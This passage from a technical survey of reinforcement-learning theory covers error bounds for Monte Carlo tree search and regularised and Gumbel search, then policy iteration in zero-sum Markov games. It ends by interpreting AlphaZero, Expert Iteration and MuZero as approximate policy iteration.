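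The chain is deterministic, so the bound would not apply to a program that never revisits a finished line. Nor would it apply to one with a prior that strongly favours continuing. Orseau and Munos therefore suggest thinking of an infinite tree without terminal states. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) objects that such worst cases do not explain why UCT succeeds in Go with limited simulations. However, these cases do show that no bound on δ can hold for every problem at a practical budget.

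The structure of the tree matters more than its size. Grill, Valko and Munos note in *Blazing the trails before beating the path* that UCT can do much worse than uniform sampling when a narrow optimal path lies inside a branch that otherwise looks bad. Their algorithm, TrailBlazer, explores more cautiously. With deterministic moves, random rewards and discount factor γ, it needs on the order of (1/e)^x samples for accuracy e, where x is the larger of 2 and log κ / log(1/γ). Here κ lies between 1 and the number of actions and measures how fast the number of near-optimal paths grows with depth. At γ = 0.9, ten times the accuracy takes 100 times as many samples if κ = 1.1 and nearly 4 million times as many if κ = 2.

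### The corrected bonus

Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the proof of Kocsis and Szepesvári is incorrect as stated. The proof requires the probability of a large deviation in the average payoffs to fall exponentially, but the step meant to establish this wrongly assumes that the payoffs are independent. Earlier work on bandits had shown that even with independent payoffs, the losses of a rule with a logarithmic bonus concentrate only polynomially. The logarithmic bonus is too small when large deviations are this likely.

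Their version replaces the bonus √(2 ln N / n) with a multiple of N^(1/4) / n^(1/2). After 10,000 visits to a state and 100 to one of its actions, the old bonus is 0.43 and the new one, with a multiplier of 1, is 1. For a tree of fixed depth h, deterministic transitions and leaf values v, they proved that the expected root estimate is within

γ^h ‖v − v*‖ + O(N^(−1/2))

of the optimal value. The first term is the error of an exact h-step search, and the second is the price of sampling. AlphaGo Zero's bonus, proportional to N^(1/2)/n, is also polynomial, and Shah and colleagues regard this as qualitative support for it. *POLY-HOOT* extends the analysis to continuous spaces.

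The depth also affects the constants. The proof requires the averages in each layer to be better behaved than those in the layer above, and it tracks how much better with an exponent. At the best rate, each layer's exponent must be 4 times that of the layer above, plus 1. The exponent must exceed 2 at the top, so it must exceed 9 in the second layer, 597 in the fifth and about 610,000 in the tenth. Bounded independent rewards at the leaves can satisfy any such requirement, but only with constants that the theorem does not specify.

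Those constants can be very large. Coquelin and Munos had considered the same N^(1/4)/n^(1/2) bonus with a multiplier of 1, and Orseau and Munos's lower bound shows that it needs more than 10^100 simulations on a chain of 25 decisions. A larger multiplier makes the search explore more, but it also spends more of its simulations on bad moves.

Even for a single layer, neither the bound of Shah and colleagues nor the theorem of Kocsis and Szepesvári constrains δ at a few hundred simulations. Suppose a state has two actions with payoffs between −1 and 1 and a gap of 0.1. Shah and colleagues' bound on the error of the average is then at least 800/√N after N simulations. At N = 400 it is at least 40, although the error can't exceed 2. It falls to 0.1 only after 64 million simulations.

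### Learning from the search

Shah and colleagues also analysed a complete learning loop. In each round, the program runs MCTS from randomly chosen states and estimates the value of every other state by averaging the root values of nearby chosen states. The next round uses these estimates as leaf values, so the loop is value iteration with h steps per round and sampling errors. If the states form a d-dimensional cube and v* changes smoothly, reaching an error of e takes on the order of e^(−(d+4)) samples, up to logarithms. No algorithm can do better than about e^(−(d+2)). With d = 2, reducing the error tenfold takes about a million times as many samples, while the lower bound increases by a factor of about 10,000.

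In 2018, Daniel Jiang, Emmanuel Ekwedike and Han Liu published a finite-sample bound for a loop closer to AlphaGo Zero. Their feedback-based tree search values leaves with both a fitted value function and a fitted policy, and refits both from the search results at the roots. Shah and colleagues object that this analysis assumes the number of samples the search needs instead of proving it, and also assumes how well the fitted functions can approximate their targets. The search error is thus an input to the bound, as δ is in the bounds for approximate policy iteration. Another objection is that the bound does not vanish even without noise. By comparison, the bound of Efroni and colleagues for search-value backups is zero when ε and δ are zero.

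### MCTS as regularised policy optimisation

The analyses so far treat MCTS as an attempt to compute optimal values. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, start instead from the visit counts, which are what AlphaZero uses. Let A be the number of actions and let

x(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (A + N)

be the share of visits that went to action a, with one extra visit each to avoid zeros. Then the PUCT score equals

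q(a) + w p(a)/x(a), where w = c √N / (A + N).

Grill and colleagues show that this is the rate at which a certain objective rises when action a gets a larger share. The objective, for a policy y, is

Σ y(a) q(a) − w KL(p, y).

The first term is the estimated value of y. The second is a penalty for leaving the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p, y) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/y(a)), which is zero when y = p. So each simulation adds a visit where it raises the objective fastest, and the visit shares climb towards the policy that maximises it. At the maximum the rate is the same number α for every action, which gives

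y(a) = w p(a) / (α − q(a)),

with α chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1.

After eight simulations of the small game, w is 0.283 and the averages are 0.5 for L and 0.7 for R. The maximising policy gives L a probability of 0.43 and R 0.57. The visit shares are still 0.6 for L and 0.4 for R, because five of the eight visits went to L before the simulations showed that R was better. If q and w stayed fixed, each visit share would be within (A − 1)/(A + N) of the maximising policy's probability. UCT can be described in the same way, with a different penalty.

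This reading gives a usable handle on δ. In the formula for y(a), α is larger than every q. So the probability of an inferior action, times the value it loses, is less than w p(a). Summing over the inferior actions, the maximising policy falls short of the best estimated value by less than

w (1 − prior of the best action).

The table shows w and the bound on the visit shares for 30 actions and c = 1.

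| Simulations N | Penalty weight w | Largest difference in visit share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.088 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.061 | 0.13 |
| 800 | 0.034 | 0.035 |

If values lie between 0 and 1, the penalty lowers the value by at most a few hundredths at 800 simulations, and by much less where the network already gives the best move a high prior. With a prior of 0.99, the loss is less than 0.0004. However, this covers only the part of δ that comes from not being greedy. It leaves out errors in the values q, which are the search's own estimates and would be wrong for an astronomically long time on the chain of decisions.

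Grill and colleagues argue that the maximising policy is a better product of the search than the visit counts, because it changes as soon as the search finds a good leaf and isn't limited to ratios of small whole numbers. They modified a scaled-down MuZero to use this policy instead of visit counts for acting, for choosing moves inside the tree and as the training target for the policy network. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the modified program scored much higher than the original with 5 simulations per move, but their scores were comparable from about 24 simulations on.

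When the changes were tested separately, most of the improvement with 5 simulations came from the new training target, as one would expect if coarse visit counts were the problem. With 50 simulations that advantage disappeared, and the remaining gain came mainly from the new way of choosing moves inside the tree, where deeper states still have few visits. On a simulated running robot with 30 effective actions, the original program was very sensitive to the number of simulations, unlike the modified one. The robot experiments used three runs per setting and the separate tests used a single game, but the settings had been tuned for the original program, which makes the comparison conservative.

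### Gumbel search

A small penalty for leaving the prior does not by itself ensure that the search improves on the network. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Three actions have values 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The network's policy therefore has an expected value of 0.2. A search that spends its two simulations on the two most probable actions and picks the better one gets 0.

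Their remedy is to choose the candidates at random, in a way that stays tied to the prior:

1. Draw a random number g(a) for every action from the Gumbel distribution. Its useful property is that the action with the highest g(a) + log p(a) is a random draw from p.
2. Take the n actions with the highest g(a) + log p(a). This amounts to drawing n actions from p without replacement.
3. Find the values q(a) of these actions.
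4. Play the one with the highest g(a) + log p(a) + f(q(a)), where f is any increasing function.

The expected value of the chosen action is at least that of an action drawn from p. The action with the highest g(a) + log p(a) in step 2 is a draw from p. The action chosen in step 4 can't have a higher g(a) + log p(a), so if it is a different action, its value must be at least as high for it to be chosen. This holds for every draw of the random numbers and therefore on average. In the counterexample, the good action is among the two candidates with probability 0.49. If f is steep enough that values decide the choice, the expected value of the chosen action is 0.49 instead of 0.2.

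The guarantee requires correct values for the candidates. In a real search the values are noisy, and the program has to decide how often to examine each candidate. Danihelka and colleagues use Sequential Halving, which divides the simulation budget equally among phases and drops half of the remaining candidates after each phase. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, there are four phases of 50 simulations. Each remaining candidate gets about 3 visits in the first phase, 6 in the second, 12 in the third, and 25 in the fourth, when two candidates are left.

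This suits the root better than UCT or PUCT, which are designed to keep the total loss over all simulations low. At the root only the final choice matters, and a bad simulated move does no harm if it provides information. Domshlak and Feldman likewise argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for online decisions. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) adopts the Gumbel method for this reason in a solver for optimisation problems, where the number of simulations is small relative to the number of actions.

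Danihelka and colleagues fill in the missing values when they train the policy network. They give each unvisited action the value of the network's own policy and make the training target proportional to p(a) exp(f(q(a))). In the counterexample, suppose the search has visited only the two worthless actions. The third then gets the value 0.2, and with f(q) = 10q its probability in the target rises from 0.2 to 0.65, even though the search never tried it, because the two favoured actions turned out to be bad. They proved that this target also improves on the network's policy if the values are exact. In practice, a program has to estimate the filled-in value with its value network.

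Gumbel versions of AlphaZero and MuZero matched the best previous results on Go, chess and Atari games. They did significantly better with few simulations, including in training runs on 9 × 9 Go with only two simulations per move. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) interprets the search inside the tree as repeated regularised improvement of the network's policy, in line with Grill and colleagues.

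The guarantee covers only the search, not the network that learns from it. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that fitting a Gaussian policy to the samples the search selects inflates the policy's variance, which lowers the return even when the mean is already optimal. The paper instead uses a discrete policy over the same candidates as the search, which the network can match exactly, though discretization introduces a bounded rounding error.

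A policy can score higher than the old one on search values and still be worse. In the tightrope problem, an agent that follows the two-step recommendation half the time scores higher than the old policy in both states under the two-step lookahead values (4.05 against 0 at the start), but its true value at the start is lower than the old policy's. To guarantee improvement after a deeper search, the new policy has to be close to the greedy one.

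### Policy mirror descent with lookahead

*Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead*, by Kimon Protopapas and Anas Barakat, makes "close to the greedy one" precise. Policy mirror descent is a family of methods that improve a policy while penalising large changes. Let q_h(s, a) be the value of taking action a and then following an optimal plan for h − 1 more steps, with the end states valued by v_π for the current policy π_k. In every state, the new policy maximises

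Σ π(a) q_h(s, a) − w_k KL(π, π_k).

Its solution multiplies each old probability by exp(q_h(s, a)/w_k) and rescales the results to sum to one. With h = 1, this update is a well-known policy gradient method. As w_k goes to zero, the update becomes policy iteration with h-step lookahead. Other measures of distance can replace KL.

The formula resembles Grill and colleagues', but with the two arguments of the KL divergence swapped. Protopapas and Barakat argue that AlphaZero is closer to their method than to ordinary mirror descent, because its search values already incorporate several moves of lookahead.

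The update is also an inexact h-greedy step. Because the new policy maximises the penalised objective, it scores at least as well as the h-greedy policy does. Its value falls short of the greedy one by at most

δ_k = w_k × KL(greedy policy, π_k),

taking the largest such product over all states. For a single greedy action, the divergence is the logarithm of one over its current probability. If that probability is 0.01, the divergence is 4.6, and a δ of 0.1 requires w_k to be at most 0.022.

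With exact lookahead values, the loss after k rounds is at most

γ^(hk) [ ‖v* − v_(π_0)‖ + (1/(1 − γ)) Σ δ_(t−1) / γ^(ht) ], summed over t = 1, …, k.

If δ_k is multiplied by γ^(2h) each round, the sum stays bounded and the loss falls at the rate γ^h, as it does for exact policy iteration with lookahead. At γ = 0.9 and h = 5, this means δ_k shrinks by about 65% per round. If δ stays constant, the loss is eventually at most δ/((1 − γ)(1 − γ^h)), which is the search-error term in the bound of Efroni and colleagues.

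A program with a fixed number of simulations has a fixed penalty weight, so its δ shrinks only as the network assigns more probability to the best moves. The theorem needs this in every state. At γ = 0.97 and h = 10, a constant δ of 0.034, the penalty weight for 800 simulations, would allow a loss of 4.3 even if every value estimate were exact. When values lie between 0 and 1, the loss cannot exceed 1 anyway, so this bound guarantees nothing.

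Errors in the lookahead values add a further term. If every estimate of q_h is within b of the truth, the bound rises by

2b / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^h)).

At γ = 0.9 this is 200b for h = 1 and 49b for h = 5. When Protopapas and Barakat estimate the values by simulation, the number of samples they need for a loss of e, with S states and A actions, is of the order

S / (h e² (1 − γ)⁶ (1 − γ^h)²) + S A / (e² (1 − γ)⁷),

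up to logarithms. Once h exceeds 1/(A(1 − γ)), which is 10 for ten actions and γ = 0.99, this improves on the earlier result for one-step mirror descent by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ). The saving is in samples, since the computation still grows exponentially with h.

In their experiments on a 64 × 64 grid at γ = 0.99, deeper lookahead took fewer rounds, as predicted, and usually less computing time. With h = 100, the method converged in one round. In a harder test, an intermediate depth worked best.

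None of this proves that AlphaZero converges, and Protopapas and Barakat know of no such proof. Their lookahead has the same depth everywhere and tries every action, while MCTS selects which actions to explore. They leave a version with selective sampling to future work. It would need a bound on b for the trees PUCT builds, and the chain of decisions shows that no useful bound holds for every problem.

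## Convergence in two-player zero-sum games

The theorems so far concern a single decision-maker, but AlphaZero plays against an opponent. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number still gives a position's value to both players. Most of the theory still holds. The exception is the version of policy iteration that most resembles self-play, which can cycle forever in games where positions recur.

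### Alternating moves

In chess and Go the players take turns and both see the whole position. Let v(s) be the value of position s to the player about to move, and r(s, a) the reward to that player. After the move it is the opponent's turn, so the value changes sign:

(T v)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) − γ v(s′) ],

where s′ is the position after move a and a finished game has value 0.

In the two-move game from the section on tree search, L leads to a choice between 0.5 and 0.4, and R to a choice between 0.9 and 0.1. When one player makes both moves, R is worth 0.9. If an opponent makes the second move, the position after L is worth −0.4 to that opponent and the position after R is worth −0.1. The first player should now choose L, which is worth 0.4.

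The minus sign makes T reverse inequalities, so T is not monotone. It becomes monotone if we measure every value from the point of view of one player, Max. T then takes a maximum at Max's positions and a minimum at those of the opponent, Min, and the values are the same apart from their signs. T is still a contraction with factor γ, because the argument for a maximum also works for a minimum.

Board games usually have no discounting, and at γ = 1 this contraction property does not guarantee convergence. Exact value iteration still finishes if every game must end. The proof is by induction on the largest number of moves that can remain from a position. If that number is one, T uses only final results, so the first round gives the correct value. If it is two, every next position already has its correct value after the first round, so the second round gives the correct value, and so on. Whatever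 the starting values, the number of rounds is at most the length of the longest game, which is 42 moves for Connect Four because the board has 42 cells.

The same argument applies to a simple form of self-play. Both players switch to greedy moves at the same time, and the new values come from following this pair of policies for m steps and then using the old values. If the old values are correct for all positions with at most n moves remaining, the greedy moves are optimal with up to n + 1 moves remaining, and the new values are correct there too. Each round therefore makes the values correct for at least one more level, whatever m is, even if games are played to the end. With h-step lookahead and search-value backups, each round adds h levels, so a five-step search would solve Connect Four in 9 rounds.

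This requires exact values for every position in every round. If each new value can be wrong by up to ε, value iteration's error grows by at most ε per level, so it is at most nε with n moves remaining. A greedy move can then lose up to twice the error at the next position. Over the first player's 21 moves in Connect Four, the total loss is at most 2ε(41 + 39 + … + 1) = 882ε. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the total loss cannot exceed 2, so the bound is informative only for ε below about 0.0023. The bound grows roughly as the square of the game's length, just as the bound for discounted problems grows roughly as the square of 1/(1 − γ).

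### Policy iteration against the best reply

Howard's improvement theorem also has a direct counterpart. Given a fixed policy μ for Max, let T_μ be the update in which Max follows μ and Min minimises. Its fixed point v_μ is the result μ guarantees against any opponent. T_μ is monotone and a contraction, and T v_μ ≥ T_μ v_μ = v_μ. The rising chain followed from these same facts, so Max's next policy, if greedy with respect to v_μ, guarantees at least as much as μ in every position, and the error shrinks by at least a factor of γ per round.

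Modified policy iteration with m applications of T_μ also converges, as Bertsekas (2021) notes in *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control*. The γ^h rate for exact lookahead carries over by the same argument. Thomas Hansen, Peter Bro Miltersen and Uri Zwick proved in 2013 that policy iteration remains strongly polynomial for turn-based games with a fixed discount factor.

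The easy evaluation step does not carry over from the single-player case. With one player, v_π is the solution of a linear system. With two, v_μ is the solution of Min's decision problem, because Min has to find the best reply to Max's policy μ. A self-play program instead evaluates μ against Min's current policy, which may be far from the best reply.

### Simultaneous moves

In other games, both players choose at the same time. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues, 2015) uses one such game, Alesia. Each player secretly bets part of a fixed budget, and the higher bet moves a token one space towards that player's goal. A predictable bet is easy to beat, so a good player has to randomise, which is called playing a mixed strategy.

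Once the next states have values, each state becomes a matrix game, a table with one row per action of Max and one column per action of Min. The entry for actions a and b is

r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′).

John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that such a table has a single value: Max can guarantee at least this much on average, and Min can prevent Max from averaging more. A linear program finds the value and both players' optimal mixed strategies. In his 1953 paper on stochastic games, now also called Markov games, Lloyd Shapley defined (T v)(s) as this value. A turn-based game is the special case in which at most one player has a choice of actions in each state.

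Shapley's T is still a contraction. If two tables differ by at most x in every entry, the expected payoffs for any pair of mixed strategies also differ by at most x, because each payoff is a weighted average of the entries. Taking the minimum and then the maximum preserves this bound. The tables for u and v differ by at most γ‖u − v‖, so their values do too. Value iteration therefore converges at the usual rate γ.

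### Why the natural policy iteration can cycle

Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a policy iteration in 1969 that keeps the linear evaluation step:

1. Improvement: solve the matrix game in every state, which gives new policies for both players.
2. Evaluation: compute the value of this pair of policies, with both held fixed.

Bertsekas describes a counterexample from the 1970s with one state besides the end of the game. The following game has the same shape. In each round Max can press on, which costs 1, or offer to stop. If Max offers, Min can accept, which ends the game at 0, or decline, which pays Max 1. Otherwise the game continues, with γ = 0.9. If continuing is worth v, the table is:

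| | Min accepts | Min declines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max offers | 0 | 1 + 0.9v |
| Max presses on | −1 + 0.9v | −1 + 0.9v |

The game is worth 0, because Max should offer and Min should accept. If the algorithm starts from v = 10, Min would accept an offer, so offering is worth 0 to Max and pressing on is worth 8. Max therefore presses on, and doing that forever is worth −10. At v = −10, Min prefers declining, which is worth −8, to accepting, which is worth 0. Offering is then worth −8 to Max and pressing on is worth −10, so Max offers and Min declines. Repeating those two choices forever is worth 10, which returns the algorithm to its starting value.

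Each player responds sensibly to the future it expects, but that future no longer occurs once the other player changes policy. The moves need not be simultaneous, since the outcome is the same if Min waits for the offer. The cycle requires the game to return to the same state, so it can't happen in Connect Four.

Partial evaluation does not always restore convergence. With m = 10, the values from the same start settle into a cycle between about 4.83 and −4.83. Value iteration goes from 10 to 8, 6.2 and 4.58, and reaches 0 in seven rounds.

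The earlier interpretation of policy iteration as Newton's method explains the difference. T is convex with one player, but with two it mixes maxima and minima and may be neither convex nor concave, so a Newton step can overshoot in either direction. In the example, the method converges only from starting values between about −1.11 and 1.11. Bertsekas notes that when the method converges, it is much faster than its competitors, which is why people kept trying to fix it.

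### The safe method and the repairs

Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp had already published the safe method in 1966. It evaluates each of Max's policies against Min's best reply, as described above for turn-based games. In the example, it stops the cycle immediately because Min's best reply to a policy of always offering is to accept, which gives the correct value of 0. But each evaluation requires solving a complete Markov decision problem for Min. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023) cites a lower bound of order 1/(1 − γ) on the number of such problems, or on the order of 100 when γ = 0.99. A learning program would have to train a new opponent to exploit each policy before improving that policy.

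Their own repair keeps the natural scheme and adds lookahead. Both players' policies are greedy with respect to T^(h−1) v, and the new values are m steps of this pair followed by T^(h−1) v. This is the search-value update with an opponent. They prove that it converges to v* from any start if

γ^(h−1) [ 1 + 2(1 + γ^m)/(1 − γ) ] < 1.

The proof can't use rising values, because Min's changes may lower them. It relies on distance instead, and a slightly sharper version of the argument fits in a few lines. Write u = T^(h−1) v, and let π be the pair of policies, so that T_π u = T u. Since u and T u are both close to v*, one step of π changes u by at most (1 + γ)‖u − v*‖. Each further step changes the result by at most γ times as much as the one before. Adding up the changes after the first step gives

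‖(T_π)^m u − v*‖ ≤ [ γ + (1 + γ)(γ − γ^m)/(1 − γ) ] ‖u − v*‖,

and ‖u − v*‖ is at most γ^(h−1) ‖v − v*‖. With enough lookahead the product is below 1.

With exact evaluation of the pair of policies, Winnicki and Srikant's condition for convergence requires 30 steps of lookahead at γ = 0.9 and 529 at γ = 0.99. In the example with offers, seven steps are enough. The condition also requires 36 steps at γ = 0.9 when m = 1, although the method is then plain value iteration and converges at any depth.

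The guaranteed rate is weak. At γ = 0.9 and h = 30, with exact evaluation, the theorem guarantees that one round multiplies the error by at most 0.94. Thirty rounds of value iteration solve the same number of matrix games as that one round and multiply the error by at most 0.04. The theorem therefore shows that deep lookahead prevents the evaluation step from doing lasting harm, but not whether that step speeds up convergence. Another theorem covers values fitted by least squares. The lasting error then depends on the misfit and on the fit's amplification factor F.

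Bertsekas's fix separates the two players' choices and evaluates policies with an update that is a contraction whatever the current policies are. The method converges even if different processors update different states at different times, but Winnicki and Srikant point out that it needs more storage.

In 1991 Jerzy Filar and Boleslaw Tolwinski proposed a repair that shortens the Newton step until the sum of squared differences between T v and v falls by enough. In 2016 Julien Pérolat and colleagues pointed out that the convergence proof assumes this sum is smooth, which is not true in general. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, confirmed that the algorithm can fail. The sum has kinks wherever a policy changes, and at a kink there may be no step short enough to pass the test. In their three-state counterexample, with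 γ = 0.6, the algorithm searches for a step size forever. Only one of the two players has a real choice in that example, so ordinary policy iteration would solve it.

Their replacement checks each Newton step before accepting it. The check uses the residual ‖T v − v‖, which is zero only at v*:

1. Find the greedy pair of policies for v, and compute the exact value u of that pair.
2. If the residual of u is at most γ times the residual of v, accept u.
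3. Otherwise apply T to u until it passes, if a set number of applications is certain to be enough. If not, discard u and use T v.

Every round therefore multiplies the residual by at most γ, as value iteration does. In the example with offers and no repair steps allowed, the algorithm rejects −10 six times and takes value-iteration steps instead. After those steps, v is 0.63, and the next greedy pair gives exactly 0.

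The method also applies to robust decision processes, in which the opponent is an imagined adversary who picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set. The inventory problems in the table are of this kind. The table gives median solution times in seconds, and a dash means that Badger and colleagues did not report a time.

| Method | Small Markov games | Large Markov games | Large inventory problems |
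| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value iteration | 3.4 | 253 | 23,630 |
| Hoffman and Karp | 0.5 | – | – |
| Winnicki and Srikant | 1.0 | – | – |
| Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak | 0.3 | 2.3 | 87 |
| Badger and colleagues, unlimited repair | 0.3 | 2.3 | 85 |

The natural method got stuck in a cycle on inventory problems, which its median times don't reflect. The checked version was just as fast and can't get stuck, but its check computes T in every state, which is impossible for a game the size of chess.

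### Errors in both steps

Perolat and colleagues extended the error analysis of approximate modified policy iteration to Markov games. In each round Max's policy μ is within δ of greedy, and the new values are (T_μ)^m v plus an error of at most ε. In the long run, the policy's loss against the best possible opponent is at most

(2γε + δ) / (1 − γ)².

This bound is the same as the single-player bound, and again it does not depend on m. The proof follows the same three quantities as before, but T_μ is no longer linear because Min's reply may change whenever the values change. The proof therefore fixes a suitable reply for Min in each comparison, which turns the equalities of the single-player proof into inequalities in the required direction.

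They also give a version for average errors, whose concentrability coefficients range over the policies of both players. The analysis extends to undiscounted games if, under every pair of policies, the game ends within some fixed number of steps with at least some fixed positive probability. The remedy of cycling through recent policies also applies to these games, and Pérolat, Piot and colleagues (2016), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Strategies*, obtained better bounds for it than for a single fixed policy.

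In self-play, it matters that T_μ includes Min's best reply over the m steps. With m = 1 this makes no difference, because a single step of the greedy pair gives T v. The bound therefore covers a program that trains on one-step search values, like that of Boige and colleagues, as long as its errors are small in every position. Training on an exact h-step root value is equally safe, since the target is T^h v. The bound doesn't apply to a program that trains on finished games against itself, because it evaluates a pair of policies instead.

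### AlphaZero-style training with guarantees

*On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (2020), by Devavrat Shah and colleagues, presents Explore-Improve-Supervise, a method modelled on AlphaGo Zero for finding the equilibrium of a turn-based game. Becker and Sunberg (2025), in *Simultaneous AlphaZero*, regard it as the closest earlier work to theirs, but the 2020 paper's guarantees cover only turn-based games, where an optimal player never needs to randomise and each node of the search tree needs only a maximum or a minimum.

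With simultaneous moves, the search has to find a mixed strategy at every node. Becker and Sunberg use regret matching. The regret of an action is how much more the player would have earned with it than with the strategy they used, and each player chooses actions with probability proportional to the actions' accumulated positive regrets. In a single matrix game with A actions per player, the average regret after N iterations is at most √(A/N) times the range of payoffs, and the average strategies are within twice that amount of an equilibrium. With three actions per player and 50 iterations, this bound still allows an error of about half the range.

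The training loop is value iteration with a search of depth h. In each round the program draws states from a fixed distribution, searches from each one with the current value network at the leaves, and fits the network to the root values. Let ε_s be the error of the search compared with T^h v, and ε_f the error of the fit. After k rounds,

‖v_k − v*‖ ≤ ρ^k ‖v_0 − v*‖ + (ε_s + ε_f)(1 − ρ^k)/(1 − ρ).

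In the sup norm, ρ = γ^h, and the bound follows from contraction and the triangle inequality. When γ = 0.9 and h = 5, the lasting error is at most 2.4 times the sum of the two errors.

Fitting controls average errors, though, and for those ρ = γ^h C, where C measures how strongly h moves can concentrate the training states. Each sequence of h joint moves leads to a distribution over states, and dividing its density by that of the training distribution gives a ratio at each state. These ratios are summed over all sequences, and C is the largest sum at any state, or its p-th root if the error is an average of p-th powers.

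This constant can be large, because each ratio averages 1 over the training distribution and the largest total is therefore at least the number of sequences. In the experiments each player has three actions, which makes nine joint moves and 9^h sequences. For squared errors, C is then at least 3^h and ρ at least (3γ)^h. The theorem requires ρ < 1, which is impossible at any search depth unless γ is below 1/3. At γ = 0.9 the condition can hold only for p of at least 21, which is again close to the sup norm. The condition is this strict because the proof replaces a maximum over sequences with a sum, so a better proof might relax it.

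The search error ε_s is also large. The theorem allows it to be about h times the exploration rate, as a fraction of the payoff range, and assumes enough simulations to reach that level. With 5% random exploration and a depth h of five, the allowed error is a quarter of the payoff range.

Becker and Sunberg analysed a program that takes its training states from a fixed distribution, but the one they ran in their main experiments takes them from self-play, and they give no guarantee for it. In self-play the states depend on the current policies, so the training distribution shifts from round to round. If both players stop entering some part of the game, the values there become outdated, and an opponent who does enter it could exploit those values.

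The program was tested on a pursuit game between two vehicles and on a game in which one satellite tries to keep another in view. With 50 searches per move, search with a learned value function beat the same search without one by 0.60 points per game in the pursuit game and 1.48 in the satellite game, averaged over both roles. A version that also started each search from learned regrets and strategies beat the version with only learned values by 0.05 and 0.73 points in direct matches. Each result comes from a single trained model, and matches among these three programs can't measure how much an opponent playing the best reply would win, which is the loss bounded by the theory of Markov games.

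## AlphaZero and MuZero written as approximate policy iteration

AlphaZero's training loop alternates between improvement and evaluation, as approximate modified policy iteration does. Silver and Barreto describe the loop as one simulation inside another. The inner simulation is the tree search, which works on temporary copies of the network's policy and values. The outer simulation is a self-play game in which the search policy chooses each move.

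Silver and colleagues use one network with two outputs, a probability p(a) for each move and a value v for the position. Training reduces the loss

(z − v)² − Σ x(a) log p(a) + c × (sum of the squared weights),

where z is the final result for the player to move (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and x(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a. The first term fits the values, the second fits the policy, and the third keeps the weights small.

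### The component map

The search is the improvement step, and δ is how far the search policy falls short of an exact h-greedy policy. The search policy chooses the moves in self-play, so the evaluation step estimates its value. The policy network is a fitted copy of the search policy. In the classification-based algorithm that set the Tetris record, the agent follows the fitted policy, so every fitting error adds to δ. In AlphaZero, a fitting error matters only indirectly, because a worse prior makes the next search worse.

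The evaluation step is a rollout to the end of the game, so m is effectively infinite. Each position in the game gets one sample of the search policy's return from that position. The value network is fit to these samples by regression, with error ε.

| Part of the theory | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Expert Iteration | MuZero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known model | yes, the rules of the game | yes, the rules of the game | no, a learned model |
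| Improvement step (error δ) | tree search guided by the policy and value outputs | tree search guided by a policy network | tree search inside the learned model |
| Fitted copy of the new policy | policy output, fitted to visit shares | policy network, fitted to the search policy | policy output, fitted to visit shares |
| Rollout length m | whole game | no value fit in the first version | whole game in board games, a few steps on Atari |
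| Value at the end of the rollout | final result | – | final result in board games, search value on Atari |
| Evaluation step (error ε) | regression on final results | value network added later | regression on the targets above |

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero share a column because they have the same kind of targets, but they separate their rounds differently. In AlphaGo Zero, a newly trained player took over self-play only after winning more than 55% of its games against the current best player. This test resembles a practical substitute for Howard's theorem but is much weaker, because a better average score against one opponent doesn't imply a better value in every position. Wins can also be circular, with player A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

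AlphaZero dropped the test and always plays with the latest network, so it starts improving each policy before it has finished evaluating it. The closest algorithm with a convergence proof is the one Tsitsiklis analysed, which changes the policy after a single complete rollout from each state. The proof assumes a single decision-maker, one-step greedy policies, a table of values and updates spread evenly across states. AlphaZero meets none of these conditions.

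*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), by Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber, independently introduced nearly the same loop under the name Expert Iteration. A tree search finds a better plan for one position at a time, and a network then generalises from those plans to other positions. The first version, which came out while the AlphaGo Zero paper was awaiting publication, had only policy networks. It therefore has no ε and most closely matches direct policy iteration, which also did well at Tetris without a value function. In the board game Hex, Expert Iteration clearly outperformed a version of REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy directly from the results of games. With search, it also beat MoHex 1.0, an established Hex program.

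MuZero extends the loop to single-player problems with rewards along the way. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, kept the final result as the value target in board games. An Atari game can last 108,000 frames, so there the target stops after n steps:

z_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + … + γ^(n−1) r_(t+n−1) + γ^n ν_(t+n).

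Here ν is the root value of the search from the state the program has reached. This is approximately the search-value update of Efroni and colleagues, with m equal to n + 1 because the root value already includes one step of the new policy. The match is not exact because MuZero's root value is an average over 50 simulations, whereas the theorem assumes the maximised value T^h v.

### Would search values improve AlphaGo Zero?

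Efroni and colleagues' theorems give little support for their conclusion that AlphaGo Zero "can be potentially improved" because it doesn't back up the values its search computes. The old-value update can fail because an m-step rollout ends in a stored value that may be badly wrong. A rollout to the end of the game, like AlphaGo Zero's, never uses a stored value. Once m is at least the number of moves left, (T_π)^m v and (T_π)^m T^(h−1) v both equal v_π, even without discounting. So AlphaGo Zero is a noisy version of policy iteration with lookahead, which the counterexample doesn't affect.

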